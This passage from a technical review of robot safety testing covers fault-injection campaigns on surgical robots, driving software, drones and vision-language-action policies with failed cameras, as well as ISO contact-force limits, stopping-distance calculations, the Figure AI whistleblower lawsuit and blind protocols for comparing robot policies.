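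The right choice depends on the purpose of the campaign. In their 1993 paper, Arlat and colleagues distinguish fault removal, which means finding and correcting weaknesses in how a system handles faults, from fault forecasting, which means estimating how well it will handle them in operation. For the warehouse robot, engineers could use a guided search while they are still changing the software. Once the software is final, they could draw a fresh random sample of faults and routes to produce the figure in the safety case.

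## What fault injection has shown on simulated and real robots

Researchers inject most faults in simulation because the faults can break a real robot. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) injected faults into a real RAVEN II, an open-source platform for research on remote surgery. Some of the faults snapped the cables in the robot's arms.

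### Faults in a surgical robot

A surgeon controls RAVEN II from a console with hand controls and a foot pedal. The robot's software turns the surgeon's movements into motor commands and sends them through USB boards to the motor controllers. A separate safety processor operates the brakes. If the software computes a command that would drive too much current through a motor, it stops sending a regular "watchdog" signal to the safety processor, which then triggers an emergency stop.

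Alemzadeh and colleagues chose their faults with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. They started from the accidents to avoid, such as injury to the patient, and listed the hazards that could lead to them: an arm moves to the wrong place, collides with something, or stops responding. For each command, they asked when giving, omitting, or mistiming it would be dangerous, then worked back to possible causes. For example, a motor command is dangerous if the software is in its emergency-stop state while the safety processor has released the brakes. A corrupted USB message could cause this mismatch, so they included corrupted USB messages among the faults they injected.

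The researchers derived 45 scenarios from the analysis and simulated them by injecting faults at 25 places in the software. They used a recording of a surgical movement in place of a surgeon. RAVEN II starts only when someone presses a physical button, so they wired a relay to the button's input and used a microcontroller to trigger it before each run. They first injected faults with a debugger that paused the running program. The control loop has to complete a cycle every millisecond, and pausing it was enough to make the instruments vibrate, so the researchers compiled the control-loop faults into the program instead.

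The researchers ran 2,146 injections. Most either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it logged the effect. These outcomes are so different that the total gives no useful failure rate. The detailed results come from 368 further injections, which they observed and recorded by hand.

In six scenarios, the arms made unintended movements that the safety mechanisms did not prevent. A constant false torque command made both arms jump and broke cables on each. Each cable repair put the robot out of use for almost an hour, and the researchers repeated the most destructive injections only a few times because of the risk of damage. In another 17 scenarios, faults in the communication between software, USB boards and safety processor left the robot stuck or unresponsive, which is a hazard during surgery even if the robot is standing still. The researchers cite a 2012 incident in which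 a commercial da Vinci robot reported repeated errors three and a half hours into a pancreas operation, and the surgeons had to switch to open surgery.

The safety mechanisms worked better against corrupted console inputs and faulty control calculations. Of 23 such scenarios, the current check caught nine, six led to unintended movement or damage, four left the robot harmlessly stopped, and three had no effect. (These published counts add up to 22.)

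The campaign also showed why the other hazards were not caught. The check for excessive current is part of the software, and no hardware checked the commands after they left the software. Nothing monitored the USB boards or the start-up procedure, in which the arms move into position. RAVEN's original specification required the safety processor to receive feedback from the motors and brakes. The robot that the researchers tested didn't have this feedback, so a safety argument based on the specification would have relied on a missing mechanism.

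### Random and targeted faults in driving software

Many faults are harmless unless they occur at a bad moment, so a campaign of randomly injected faults can run for weeks without finding a hazard. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) found this when they tested two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulation. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane, neither of which happened in any fault-free run.

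In 2,400 runs, researchers flipped randomly chosen bits in the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none led to a hazard. The researchers expect a backup system to take over when the software fails, but they did not test this. Random single errors in the values that software modules pass to each other also caused no hazards. In total, the researchers made about 5,000 random injections over several weeks.

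A brief error rarely matters because new sensor data soon replaces the wrong value, and the controller smooths out sudden changes. Longer faults sometimes caused hazards. After a fault held the throttle at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames, the car braked and recovered in one run but had too little time to stop in another.

To find dangerous single faults, Jha and colleagues defined a safety margin,

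δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is how far it needs to stop. In one of their examples, another car cuts in on a motorway and reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment makes δ negative, and the cars collide.

A *Bayesian network*, a model of how variables influence each other's probabilities, predicts the car's speed and position just after each possible fault. The program selects the faults for which δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.

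The researchers applied this method to three Apollo scenarios. Each had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, which made 98,400 possible faults. The method selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) led to hazards, nearly all of them collisions with a pedestrian. The hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. The method found no critical faults in the scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane.

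The headline speed-up of 3,690 times compares the four hours of selection with the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario. Including the 54 hours of simulation, the speed-up is still about 250 times. The comparison with random injection is less direct than it looks, because many of the random faults were of other kinds. If the method missed no hazards, about one in 640 of the possible faults (460 of 295,200) causes a hazard, so even random sampling from the same list would take thousands of runs to find more than a few.

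### Sensor failures in drones

*Avis* uses a simpler rule for choosing when to inject a fault. It makes simulated sensors fail when a drone's autopilot changes modes, such as from flying home to landing, because different code handles the same failure in each mode. The researchers compared this with three other methods on ArduPilot and PX4, giving each method two hours per test flight. *Avis* found 165 unsafe scenarios and random injection found five. A version of the Bayesian method found two, and an improved version that used *Avis*'s search order found 70.

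Most of *Avis*'s advantage over the improved Bayesian method came from take-off and landing, which are short phases of flight. *Avis* found 60 unsafe scenarios during take-off and 24 during landing, while the improved method found four and one. The basic Bayesian method's poor result is weak evidence about the original, because the *Avis* team built their own version for drones, and it needed about ten seconds to assess each candidate fault.

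The 165 scenarios led to ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed. In one, ArduPilot lost its accelerometer less than two metres above the ground at the end of a landing. Its fail-safe started flying the drone home using GPS, which measures height too imprecisely for a climb from so low, and the drone crashed. At normal height the same response is safe. Landing took less than four seconds of an 80-second flight, so random injection would have needed nearly ten hours for a 98% chance of finding the bug.

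*Avis* also found all five known bugs that the researchers put back into the code. One of these appeared only after two failures. PX4 could handle the loss of either its GPS or its battery sensor, but flew away if it lost the GPS and then the battery sensor.

*Avis* injects only clean failures, in which the sensor stops and the software learns that it has failed. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong values could be harder to handle. The simulated flights also had no bad weather or obstacles. PX4 now has its own tool for triggering failures, but support varies by type of failure and between simulators and real vehicles, according to PX4's *System Failure Injection* page.

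### Computing faults in drones and robot arms

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) flipped one bit per flight in the programs that a simulated drone uses to perceive its surroundings, plan a path and follow it. They ran 100 flights for each program and 100 without faults. A wrong bit in the drone's map of obstacles made almost no difference, because neighbouring cells still showed the obstacle, but faults in planning and control lowered the success rate by up to 8% and lengthened flights by up to 57.3%.

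Hsiao and colleagues then tested two safeguards under the same kind of fault. The first raises an alarm when a value changes by an unusual amount. The second uses a small neural network, trained on fault-free flights, to detect unusual combinations of changes. After an alarm from either one, the software repeats the calculation. In the best cases, the first safeguard recovered 89.6% of the flights that would otherwise have failed, and the second recovered 100%.

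These safeguards suit the injected fault because a flipped bit is usually gone when the program recalculates the value. A software bug or a damaged sensor would produce the same wrong answer again, so the recovery rates don't apply to those faults.

Hsiao and colleagues also left out faults in memory because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect it. In *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021) studied chips that check a robot's possible movements for collisions. The chips store the 3D shape of the space that each movement sweeps through. A flipped bit can remove part of this shape, so that a path through an obstacle looks clear. Protecting all of the memory would be expensive, raising the estimated cost of a chip from about $60 to $70.

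Shah and colleagues therefore ranked the bits by how much of the swept space's surface a flip would leave unchecked. Protecting the highest-ranked bits gave a failure rate 12.3 times lower, on average, than protecting the same amount of memory chosen uniformly. The ranking also let them estimate the effect of faults with 23,000 times fewer injections than testing every case would require.

### Limiting the harm of a failure

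A robot can also prepare for failures that no safeguard catches. For example, it can carry a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, in case it drops the bottle. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, express this idea as a cost for a motion planner to minimise:

Σₜ [*V*(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) + *w* Σⱼ Σᵢ *P*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *e*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ | failure) · *S*(*e*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)].

Here *V* is the cost of moving from one state *x* to the next. *P* is the probability that a failure at time *t* would make *r*ⱼ (the robot's body, its load or the load's contents) harm *e*ᵢ, a nearby person or object. *S* is the severity of that harm, and *w* sets the weight given to safety relative to efficiency. The formula leaves out the probability of the failure because the aim is to limit the damage if a failure happens.

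The researchers estimate *P* from how much the load and the object overlap when seen from above. If the load is directly over half of a glass, *P* is at least 0.5. They tested the estimate in FailBench, their new simulator for robot failures. FailBench can simulate failures of joints, sensors, grippers and power, but this test covered only dropped loads. A robot arm carried a load along four paths, 60 times each, with a 25% chance of dropping it in each run, which gives about 15 drops per path.

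| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost (*w* = 1) | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The prediction was correct about which path was safest and which was most harmful. But predicted harm was almost equal on paths 1 and 3, while observed harm was eight times as high on path 1 as on path 3. With so few drops, one or two hits on a fragile object can change the average a lot. The overlap also doesn't account for where an object might bounce or roll after it lands.

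Path 2 has the lowest total cost, so a planner using this formula with *w* = 1 would choose the path with the most observed harm. With *w* between about 1.2 and 4.7, it would choose path 3, which had one-fourteenth as much harm, and with a larger *w* it would choose path 4, which had the least. The weight therefore matters as much as the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues scored existing paths and have not yet built the cost into a planner, so whether the method makes a robot safer is still untested, even in simulation.

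### Robot policies with black or frozen cameras

The most detailed evidence on how faults affect learned policies comes from Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on a robot arm with one camera showing the whole scene and another on its wrist. In each fault, one camera fails while the other keeps working. In a blackout, the failed camera's image turns black, as it might if someone covered the lens. In a freeze, the policy keeps receiving that camera's image from the moment the fault began, as it might after a communication failure.

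The researchers trained each model with and without *proprioception*, here meaning the robot's own measurements of its gripper's position and orientation and its fingers' position. The main simulated experiment has 150 runs per condition, covering ten tabletop tasks with 15 starting arrangements each. The table shows some of the results for π0.5 with proprioception when the fault is present from the start of the run.

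| Camera input | Success | Moved another object | Sustained high force | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

When the wrist camera's image was black, the robot usually failed without doing much damage. When the image was frozen, the robot pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least five consecutive time steps (a quarter of a second) in over a third of the runs. The success rates, 21.3% and 0%, barely reflect this difference.

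The difference in success doesn't explain the difference in force. GR00T without proprioception never succeeded with either wrist-camera fault, but its rate of sustained high force was 0% under blackout and 33.3% under freezing. It also exceeded a joint's speed limit in 18% of runs under blackout and 90% under freezing.

Failed runs also last longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for something else to go wrong. But when the researchers counted only the first 105 steps of each π0.5 run, the robot still moved another object in 23.3% of runs with a frozen wrist camera image and 2.0% of runs with a black one.

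The force figures need more caution because they come from a simulator's contact model and include the robot pressing on itself or on the table. The records don't show which contact produced the highest force, so the 36% is not a rate of dangerous impacts on people or objects.

### How a frozen image leads the arm astray

A frozen camera image is almost correct at first. Suh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each movement command and the command from a matching run without the fault. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With π0.5 and a frozen wrist-camera image, the median fell from 1.00 over the first 20 steps to −0.10 over steps 50 to 79. With a black image, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.74.

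A likely explanation is that the frozen image still shows the target some distance away, so the policy keeps moving towards it after the arm should have stopped. A black image gives no false information about where the target is. It also made the policies command smaller movements, which gave the arm fewer chances to hit something.

Blackout is sometimes less safe than freezing. When the wrist camera blacked out after the gripper had closed, and the policy had no proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs and GR00T in 42.7%. When the camera froze instead, each dropped it in 6.7%. With proprioception, blackout led to drops in only 4.0% of runs for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, too close to the rates under freezing to show a clear difference.

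Which camera mattered most also changed during the task. When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5's success rate fell to 0%, but when it froze after the gripper closed, the policy still succeeded in 69.3% of runs. When the scene camera froze after the gripper closed, the policy succeeded in only 6.7%. This is consistent with the policy relying on the wrist camera to grasp an object and on the scene camera to put it in the right place.

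One camera counts as a backup for another in a safety case only if the policy can do the task with the backup, or at least stop safely. To test how far the policies can use one camera in place of the other, Suh and colleagues erased the objects from the wrist camera's image and left everything else visible. Success fell to between 0% and 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Proprioception made no difference to success here, because it gives the policy the gripper's position but not the objects' positions.

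### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a WidowX, a small robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They used π0.5, with ten trials per condition and faults that lasted from the start. With proprioception, the results were:

| Camera input | Successes in ten trials |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10 |
| Scene camera black | 9 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 |
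| Wrist camera black | 0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 |

Wrist-camera faults were severe on the real arm, as they were in simulation. A black scene camera did much less harm on the real arm than in simulation, but the robot, task and training data all differed, and ten trials leave wide uncertainty. Proprioception helped here too, since the version without it failed every trial with a black or frozen scene camera.

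In two of the nine successful trials in which the scene camera's image was black, the arm touched something it should not have. It made no such contact in the ten trials with normal cameras. If the safety requirements forbid this contact, the two trials are unsafe successes.

In simulation, freezing drove the arm's joints close to their limits much more often than blackout did. This did not happen consistently on the real arm. One possible reason is that its controller cuts off commands that are too large or that would take a joint too near its limit. This could prevent some of the extreme movements seen in simulation, and a test of the policy alone would miss this protection.

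The trials didn't measure contact force. An operator noted whether the arm touched another object or dropped the block, and the robot recorded its joint positions. The evidence for the large difference in sustained force between blackout and freezing therefore comes only from simulation, as do the results about faults that begin after the gripper closes.

### Mitigations that restore success and add contact

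Suh and colleagues tried two ways to make the policies more robust to faults, again only in simulation. In *blackout training*, they replaced one camera's image with a black one in 20% of the training examples. For π0.5 with proprioception, training with a black scene camera raised success under that fault from 22% to 94%. It also raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53%.

Unintended contact could rise along with success. For π0.5 without proprioception, blackout training raised success with the wrist camera blacked out from 0% to 56%. The share of time steps in which the robot touched other objects also rose, from 0.4% to 3.5%. Part of this increase is probably due to the robot moving again, since the policy without blackout training touched other objects in 2.3% of steps even with normal cameras.

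With a frozen wrist camera, task success stayed at or near zero after the same training, and contact rose from 5.9% to 10% of steps. But the share of steps in which a joint moved too fast fell from 2.9% to 0.4%, so measuring only joint speed would have made the training look like an improvement.

The other method needs no retraining. When a program detects a black or frozen image, it replaces the policy's internal representation of that image with an average taken from normal images. With a black scene camera, the method raised the number of successful runs for π0.5 with proprioception from 34 to 97 out of 150, but the share of runs in which the robot moved another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. With either camera frozen from the start, the method raised success and reduced contact. However, when the wrist camera went black around the moment of grasping, the method reduced successes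 from 115 to 76.

The detector is also closely matched to the injected faults. It responds when every pixel is exactly zero or when an image exactly repeats the previous one. A real camera with a hand over its lens would probably still record some light or noise, so the detector might not respond. Engineers would have to test it with covered lenses before claiming that it handles them.

### Patterns across the campaigns

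In tests on a physical RAVEN II robot, the effect of a fault depended on when it was injected. False motor speeds made an instrument hit the surface below it during start-up, but had no effect afterwards. Impossible positions from the console made the arms jump only after start-up was complete. Testing only one phase would have missed one of these hazards. Engineers could list the warehouse robot's phases, such as docking, turning into an aisle and lowering a load, and inject each fault in every phase. They could then use a guided search to look for the worst moment within each phase.

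The outcome measures also have to fit the robot's use. An emergency stop is a safe failure for a warehouse robot on a level floor, but a surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation is a hazard to the patient. For a robot arm, the success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that barely moves from one that pushes hard against a table.

Several protective responses in these campaigns created hazards or were not tested. ArduPilot's fail-safe caused a crash near the ground, replacing the image made π0.5 worse at grasping, and Jha and colleagues assumed that a backup would handle the software crashes they caused. A safety case that relies on such a response needs runs in which the fault occurs, the response starts, and the robot reaches a safe state.

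Only the RAVEN II campaign and the 100 WidowX trials used physical robots. The findings about driving software, drones, motion-planning chips and dropped objects come from simulation. The bugs that *Avis* found are probably real, because its simulator runs the autopilots' actual software. The forces caused by a frozen camera are less certain, so a useful next step would be to repeat the WidowX trials with a force sensor under the table and to start some faults after the gripper has closed.

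## Physical experiments

Some physical experiments measure a quantity that a safety limit refers to, such as the force of a robot arm against a person's hand. In others, such as the WidowX trials, researchers count how often a robot succeeds at its tasks or breaks a rule. An engineer who measures force looks for the worst case, so the arm should carry its heaviest load at its highest permitted speed. When researchers compare two policies, they should test both under the same conditions, similar to those in which the robot will be used.

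### Limits for contact with people

The main limits for industrial robots are in ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an international standard that covers how companies combine a robot with tools, workpieces and other machines. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition did not address robots that share their space with people. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, filled the gap in 2016 with limits on force, pressure and speed, and the 2025 edition took over most of its requirements.

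Two of the protective methods in the standard depend on physical measurements. Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it touches. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must stop before it reaches the person. The annex on calculating the separation distance is binding, but the annexes with the contact limits and the procedure for checking them are "informative", meaning they offer guidance.

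The contact limits in *ISO/TS 15066* come from studies of when pressure starts to hurt, according to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022). Researchers can ask volunteers when a push becomes painful, but they can't test how much force would break a volunteer's bone. Kirschner and colleagues note a lack of data on actual injuries. A reading just above the limit therefore suggests that the contact would be painful, not that it would cause an injury.

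The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a complete application as safe for contact. The same arm poses a different hazard when holding a hot metal bolt than when holding a box of tissues. The abstract of an American technical report on contact tests, reproduced by StandICT.eu, likewise warns against considering a force-limited robot safe "out of the box".

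ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover many of the robots in the news. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, which leaves out household robots and robots that serve customers. It also doesn't address the driving hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. Engineers can use its methods on a warehouse robot, but meeting the standard would not show that the robot drives safely.

### Measuring force and pressure

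The ISO specification *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) describes how to measure contact. Engineers use a device with a force sensor, a soft cover and a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body. A pressure sensor on the surface shows how the force spreads over the contact area.

Suppose that an arm places metal parts in a box, and that a worker's hand could get caught between the gripper and the edge of the box. A test might go as follows:

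1. The engineers identify the place where the gripper could trap the hand and mount the device there on a rigid support.
2. They run the real program, with the real gripper, part and speed, until the gripper hits the device and the robot reacts.
3. They repeat the impact and compare the highest force and pressure with the limits for the hand.
4. They record the robot's settings, the position of the device and every reading.

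The device can stay fixed in this test because a trapped hand can't move away. A hand in open space would recoil, which lowers the force. For that case, the specification describes a device with a movable measuring unit and a way to convert readings from a fixed device.

Measuring only force can miss a dangerous edge. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force through a corner of half a square centimetre produces 200 newtons per square centimetre.

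Force readings can vary a lot even when the robot repeats the same movement. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 ± 44 newtons across 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second, against a limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact. The paper attributes the scatter to the exact moment of the stop command and to how close the robot came to hitting the middle of the measuring device, in line with its spring. The device had foam on it, and the paper estimates that the force without the foam would be about 20% higher, or 117 ± 53 newtons.

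The researchers conclude that the contacts are safe because both averages are below the limit of 140, but a person experiences a single impact, which can exceed the limit even when the average of 60 doesn't. If ±53 is a standard deviation and the readings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the impacts without foam would exceed the limit. The true share could be smaller, because part of the scatter is measurement error, or larger, because an off-centre hit may give too low a reading. A safety case should report the highest readings along with the average, and engineers should improve the alignment before they rely on either.

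### How speed, payload and pose change the force

ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for estimating the peak force when a robot hits a part of the body that can recoil. It has the same form as the formula for a simulated bump, but it uses the masses of both the robot and the person:

*F* = *v*√(*μk*),  *μ* = 1/(1/*m*_r + 1/*m*_h),  *m*_r = *M*/2 + *m*_L.

Here *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *m*_h is its mass. The robot's effective mass *m*_r is *M*/2 + *m*_L, where *M* is the mass of its moving parts and *m*_L is the mass of its load.

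The table applies the formula to an invented arm with 20 kg of moving parts, travelling at 0.5 metres per second. Kirschner and colleagues list the specification's values for the body. A hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and a back has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre. For the trapped hand, *m*_h is infinite.

| Contact | 2 kg load | 10 kg load |
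|---|---|---|
| Hand that can recoil | 104 N | 105 N |
| Back that can recoil | 284 N | 342 N |
| Trapped hand | 474 N | 612 N |

The robot's extra 8 kg barely changes the force on a hand that can recoil, because the light hand moves away whatever the robot weighs, but it adds 29% to the force on a trapped hand. Doubling the speed doubles the force in every case.

The specification is ambiguous about a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues found that it defines *quasi-static* contact in one place as contact with a body part that can't recoil, and in another as contact that also lasts for an extended time. Many robots back away as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot briefly hits a trapped hand, the contact meets the first definition but not the second. An engineer could therefore treat it as *transient* contact, which has a higher limit, and use the formula with a hand of 0.6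 kg. In the example with a 2 kg load, the robot may move 4.6 times as fast if the hand is treated as free rather than trapped, for any given force limit. Readers of the safety case need to know which interpretation the engineers chose.

The formula also needs the mass of the robot's moving parts. Kirschner and colleagues studied four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer's data for only one. For another, they had to use the mass of the whole robot, which should overestimate the force.

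A single mass is a simplification, because the effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. An almost straight arm can't easily give way along its own length, so a person hit by the end of it feels a much larger mass than if the arm were bent and could give way at several joints. ISO/TS 15066 advises avoiding contact near these almost straight poses. For less extreme poses, engineers can calculate the effective mass from a model of the joints, or repeat the measurement at several places in the robot's working area.

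Wear can also change the result. Padding hardens or tears, and a robot that detects collisions from its motor currents may take longer to react if friction in its gears has increased. A measurement on a new robot therefore needs repeating after long use, and also after a change of gripper.

### Measuring stopping time and distance

To measure how quickly a robot stops, engineers attach a position sensor to it or film it with a fast camera, trigger a stop while it moves, and record how long and how far it travels before it stands still. They should trigger the actual safety device, for example by putting an object through its light curtain. If they send a stop command straight to the controller, the measurement leaves out the delays of the sensor and the network.

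The distance has two parts. During the reaction time *T*_r the robot continues at speed *v*, and then it brakes. If the brakes can apply a force *F*_b to a robot of mass *m*, the total distance is

*D* = *vT*_r + *mv*²/(2*F*_b).

Doubling a robot's speed doubles the distance it travels before braking begins and quadruples the distance it travels while braking. A heavier load lengthens the braking distance in proportion to the total mass. Extending a rotating arm also lengthens it, because a weight is harder to stop when it is farther from the joint. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, therefore called for stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach.

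Under speed and separation monitoring, a person may keep walking towards the robot while it stops. The required distance is

*S* = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *D*_s + *C* + *Z*,

where *v*_h is the person's speed, *v*_r is the robot's speed, *T*_s is the braking time and *D*_s is the braking distance. *C* allows for a person reaching past the point where the sensor detects them, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions. Where the system doesn't measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 metres per second.

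For example, if an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds, it travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.30 metres while braking. The person walks 0.80 metres in the same half second, so the required distance is 1.25 metres plus *C* and *Z*.

If worn brakes lose 20% of their force, the braking time rises to 0.5 seconds and the required distance to about 1.49 metres. The arm travels only 7.5 cm further. The other 16 cm of the increase is the extra distance the person walks while the arm brakes, which a test of the arm's stopping distance alone would not measure.

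### The impact tests in the Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit involving humanoid robots also concerns contact measurements. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

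Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the complaint alleges internal impact tests on the company's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. Futurism quotes a second comparison, "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and gashed a refrigerator's steel door. Futurism and Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, say the gash was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News says three-quarters.

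Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. These accounts date from shortly after the lawsuit was filed, when no court had ruled on the allegations.

The two comparisons are hard to assess without the readings in newtons. If they refer to the same impacts, they imply that a skull breaks at less than ten times the force that causes pain. Whether that is plausible depends on which bone the robot hits, over what area and for how long. An independent engineer would also need to know the robot's speed and pose, the stiffness of the measuring device, and whether the robot's normal speed limits were active.

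Even if the readings are right, they measure how much harm a blow could do, not how likely one is. Large industrial arms can easily kill, so factories keep people away from them with fences or sensors. A humanoid that works next to people has no fence, so its safety case would have to show that it can't strike at that speed or that it stops in time. The alleged refrigerator incident suggests that a malfunction could produce a hard blow without warning.

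### A fair comparison of robot policies

Force measurements don't show how often a robot hits anything. Engineers have to watch the robot work and count, and small differences in procedure can bias the count. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) published one of the most careful protocols in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team trained *large behaviour models*, which are policies trained on many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

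The team grouped the trials into bundles. Each bundle consisted of one run of every policy, in random order, from the same starting scene. If one policy had run in the morning and another in the evening, a change in the light could have looked like a difference in skill. In Cowling's experiment with the green ball, the same policy started far more often in a brighter room. Before each run, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched a saved image of the scene overlaid on the screen.

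The evaluators did not know which policy was running. They make several judgements in every trial, such as whether the objects are close enough to their starting positions, when to end a hopeless attempt, and whether a badly placed cup counts as a success. An evaluator who knew which policy was running and hoped the new one would do better could unintentionally bias each of these judgements.

Written criteria leave less room for such judgements. The Toyota team's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with 6.3% of the individual answers. Errors of this size matter little when comparing two policies, but they rule out claims about events much rarer than the errors, as wrong labels in recorded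 data do.

The criteria must also define when a trial ends. When turning a mug upright, the policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, contrary to what the team expected. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, whereas the human operator decided when to stop a real one. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, their success rate was similarly low.

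The main results of the Toyota study are success rates and the share of each task that the robot completed. A safety study could use the same protocol with criteria for violations that are as specific as those for success. One such criterion is "touches anything except the cup and the tray", which two evaluators can apply in the same way, unlike "moves dangerously".

A log of the software version, camera settings and calibration helps others work out which trials are affected when somebody discovers a mistake later. After the evaluations, for example, the Toyota team found an error in how they had scaled the training data, and reported that it might have affected the models that had no further training on a single task.

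Reports should also account for every trial. An operator who blames a failure on a loose cable and repeats the run may be right, but if nobody checks the cables after a success, the repeats inflate the success rate. Experimenters should therefore set the rules for discarding runs before the first trial. The published Toyota results leave out some of the nearly 2,700 runs because those runs came from earlier rounds of the work, a reason that doesn't depend on the runs' outcomes.

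### What blind trials have found

The Toyota team took a model trained on many tasks, trained it further on the task being tested, and compared it with a policy trained only on that task. The table gives the number of real-robot comparisons in which the statistical test showed a clear advantage for the multitask model.

| Tasks and measure | Comparisons | Clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, normal conditions: success | 3 | 2 |
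| Familiar tasks, changed conditions: success | 5 | 2 |
| New, complex tasks: success | 5 | 2 |
| New, complex tasks: share of steps completed | 5 | 4 |

The single-task policy never had a clearly higher success rate than the multitask model. Across the combined tasks, the multitask model did better in both normal and changed conditions. It also needed fewer demonstrations. When setting a breakfast table, a multitask model trained on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

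Without the further training, the multitask model had no clear advantage in any of eight real-world comparisons and did worse in three. Someone who tested only this version might have concluded that multitask training was useless.

More than half of the comparisons of success rates showed no clear difference, even with 50 trials on each side. Counting completed steps gave a clearer result on the complex tasks, because a robot that completes nine steps out of ten scores better than one that never moves. Similarly, in safety tests, recording how close the robot came to a glass, or how hard it pressed, gives more information per trial than recording only whether anything broke.

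The success rates would be of little use in a safety case. The team made the tasks hard enough to bring success near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and notes that easier starting positions would raise the rates. The results also apply only to the networks tested, since training the same design again might produce a network that behaves differently.

RoboArena (2025), by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, compares robot policies in varied scenes instead of identical ones. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. In each session, an evaluator ran two policies without knowing their identities and judged which did better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies, which the researchers found more accurate than rankings from conventional tests at a single site.

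The variety in RoboArena's evaluations helps expose a policy that works only in its developers' laboratory. But an evaluator's preference for one policy over another doesn't show that either is safe, since both may have knocked over a glass. The tasks evaluators choose are also not a random sample of what customers would ask the robot to do. RoboArena would be more useful for safety if evaluators also recorded which violations from a shared list occurred.

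### Why physical trials stay small and careful

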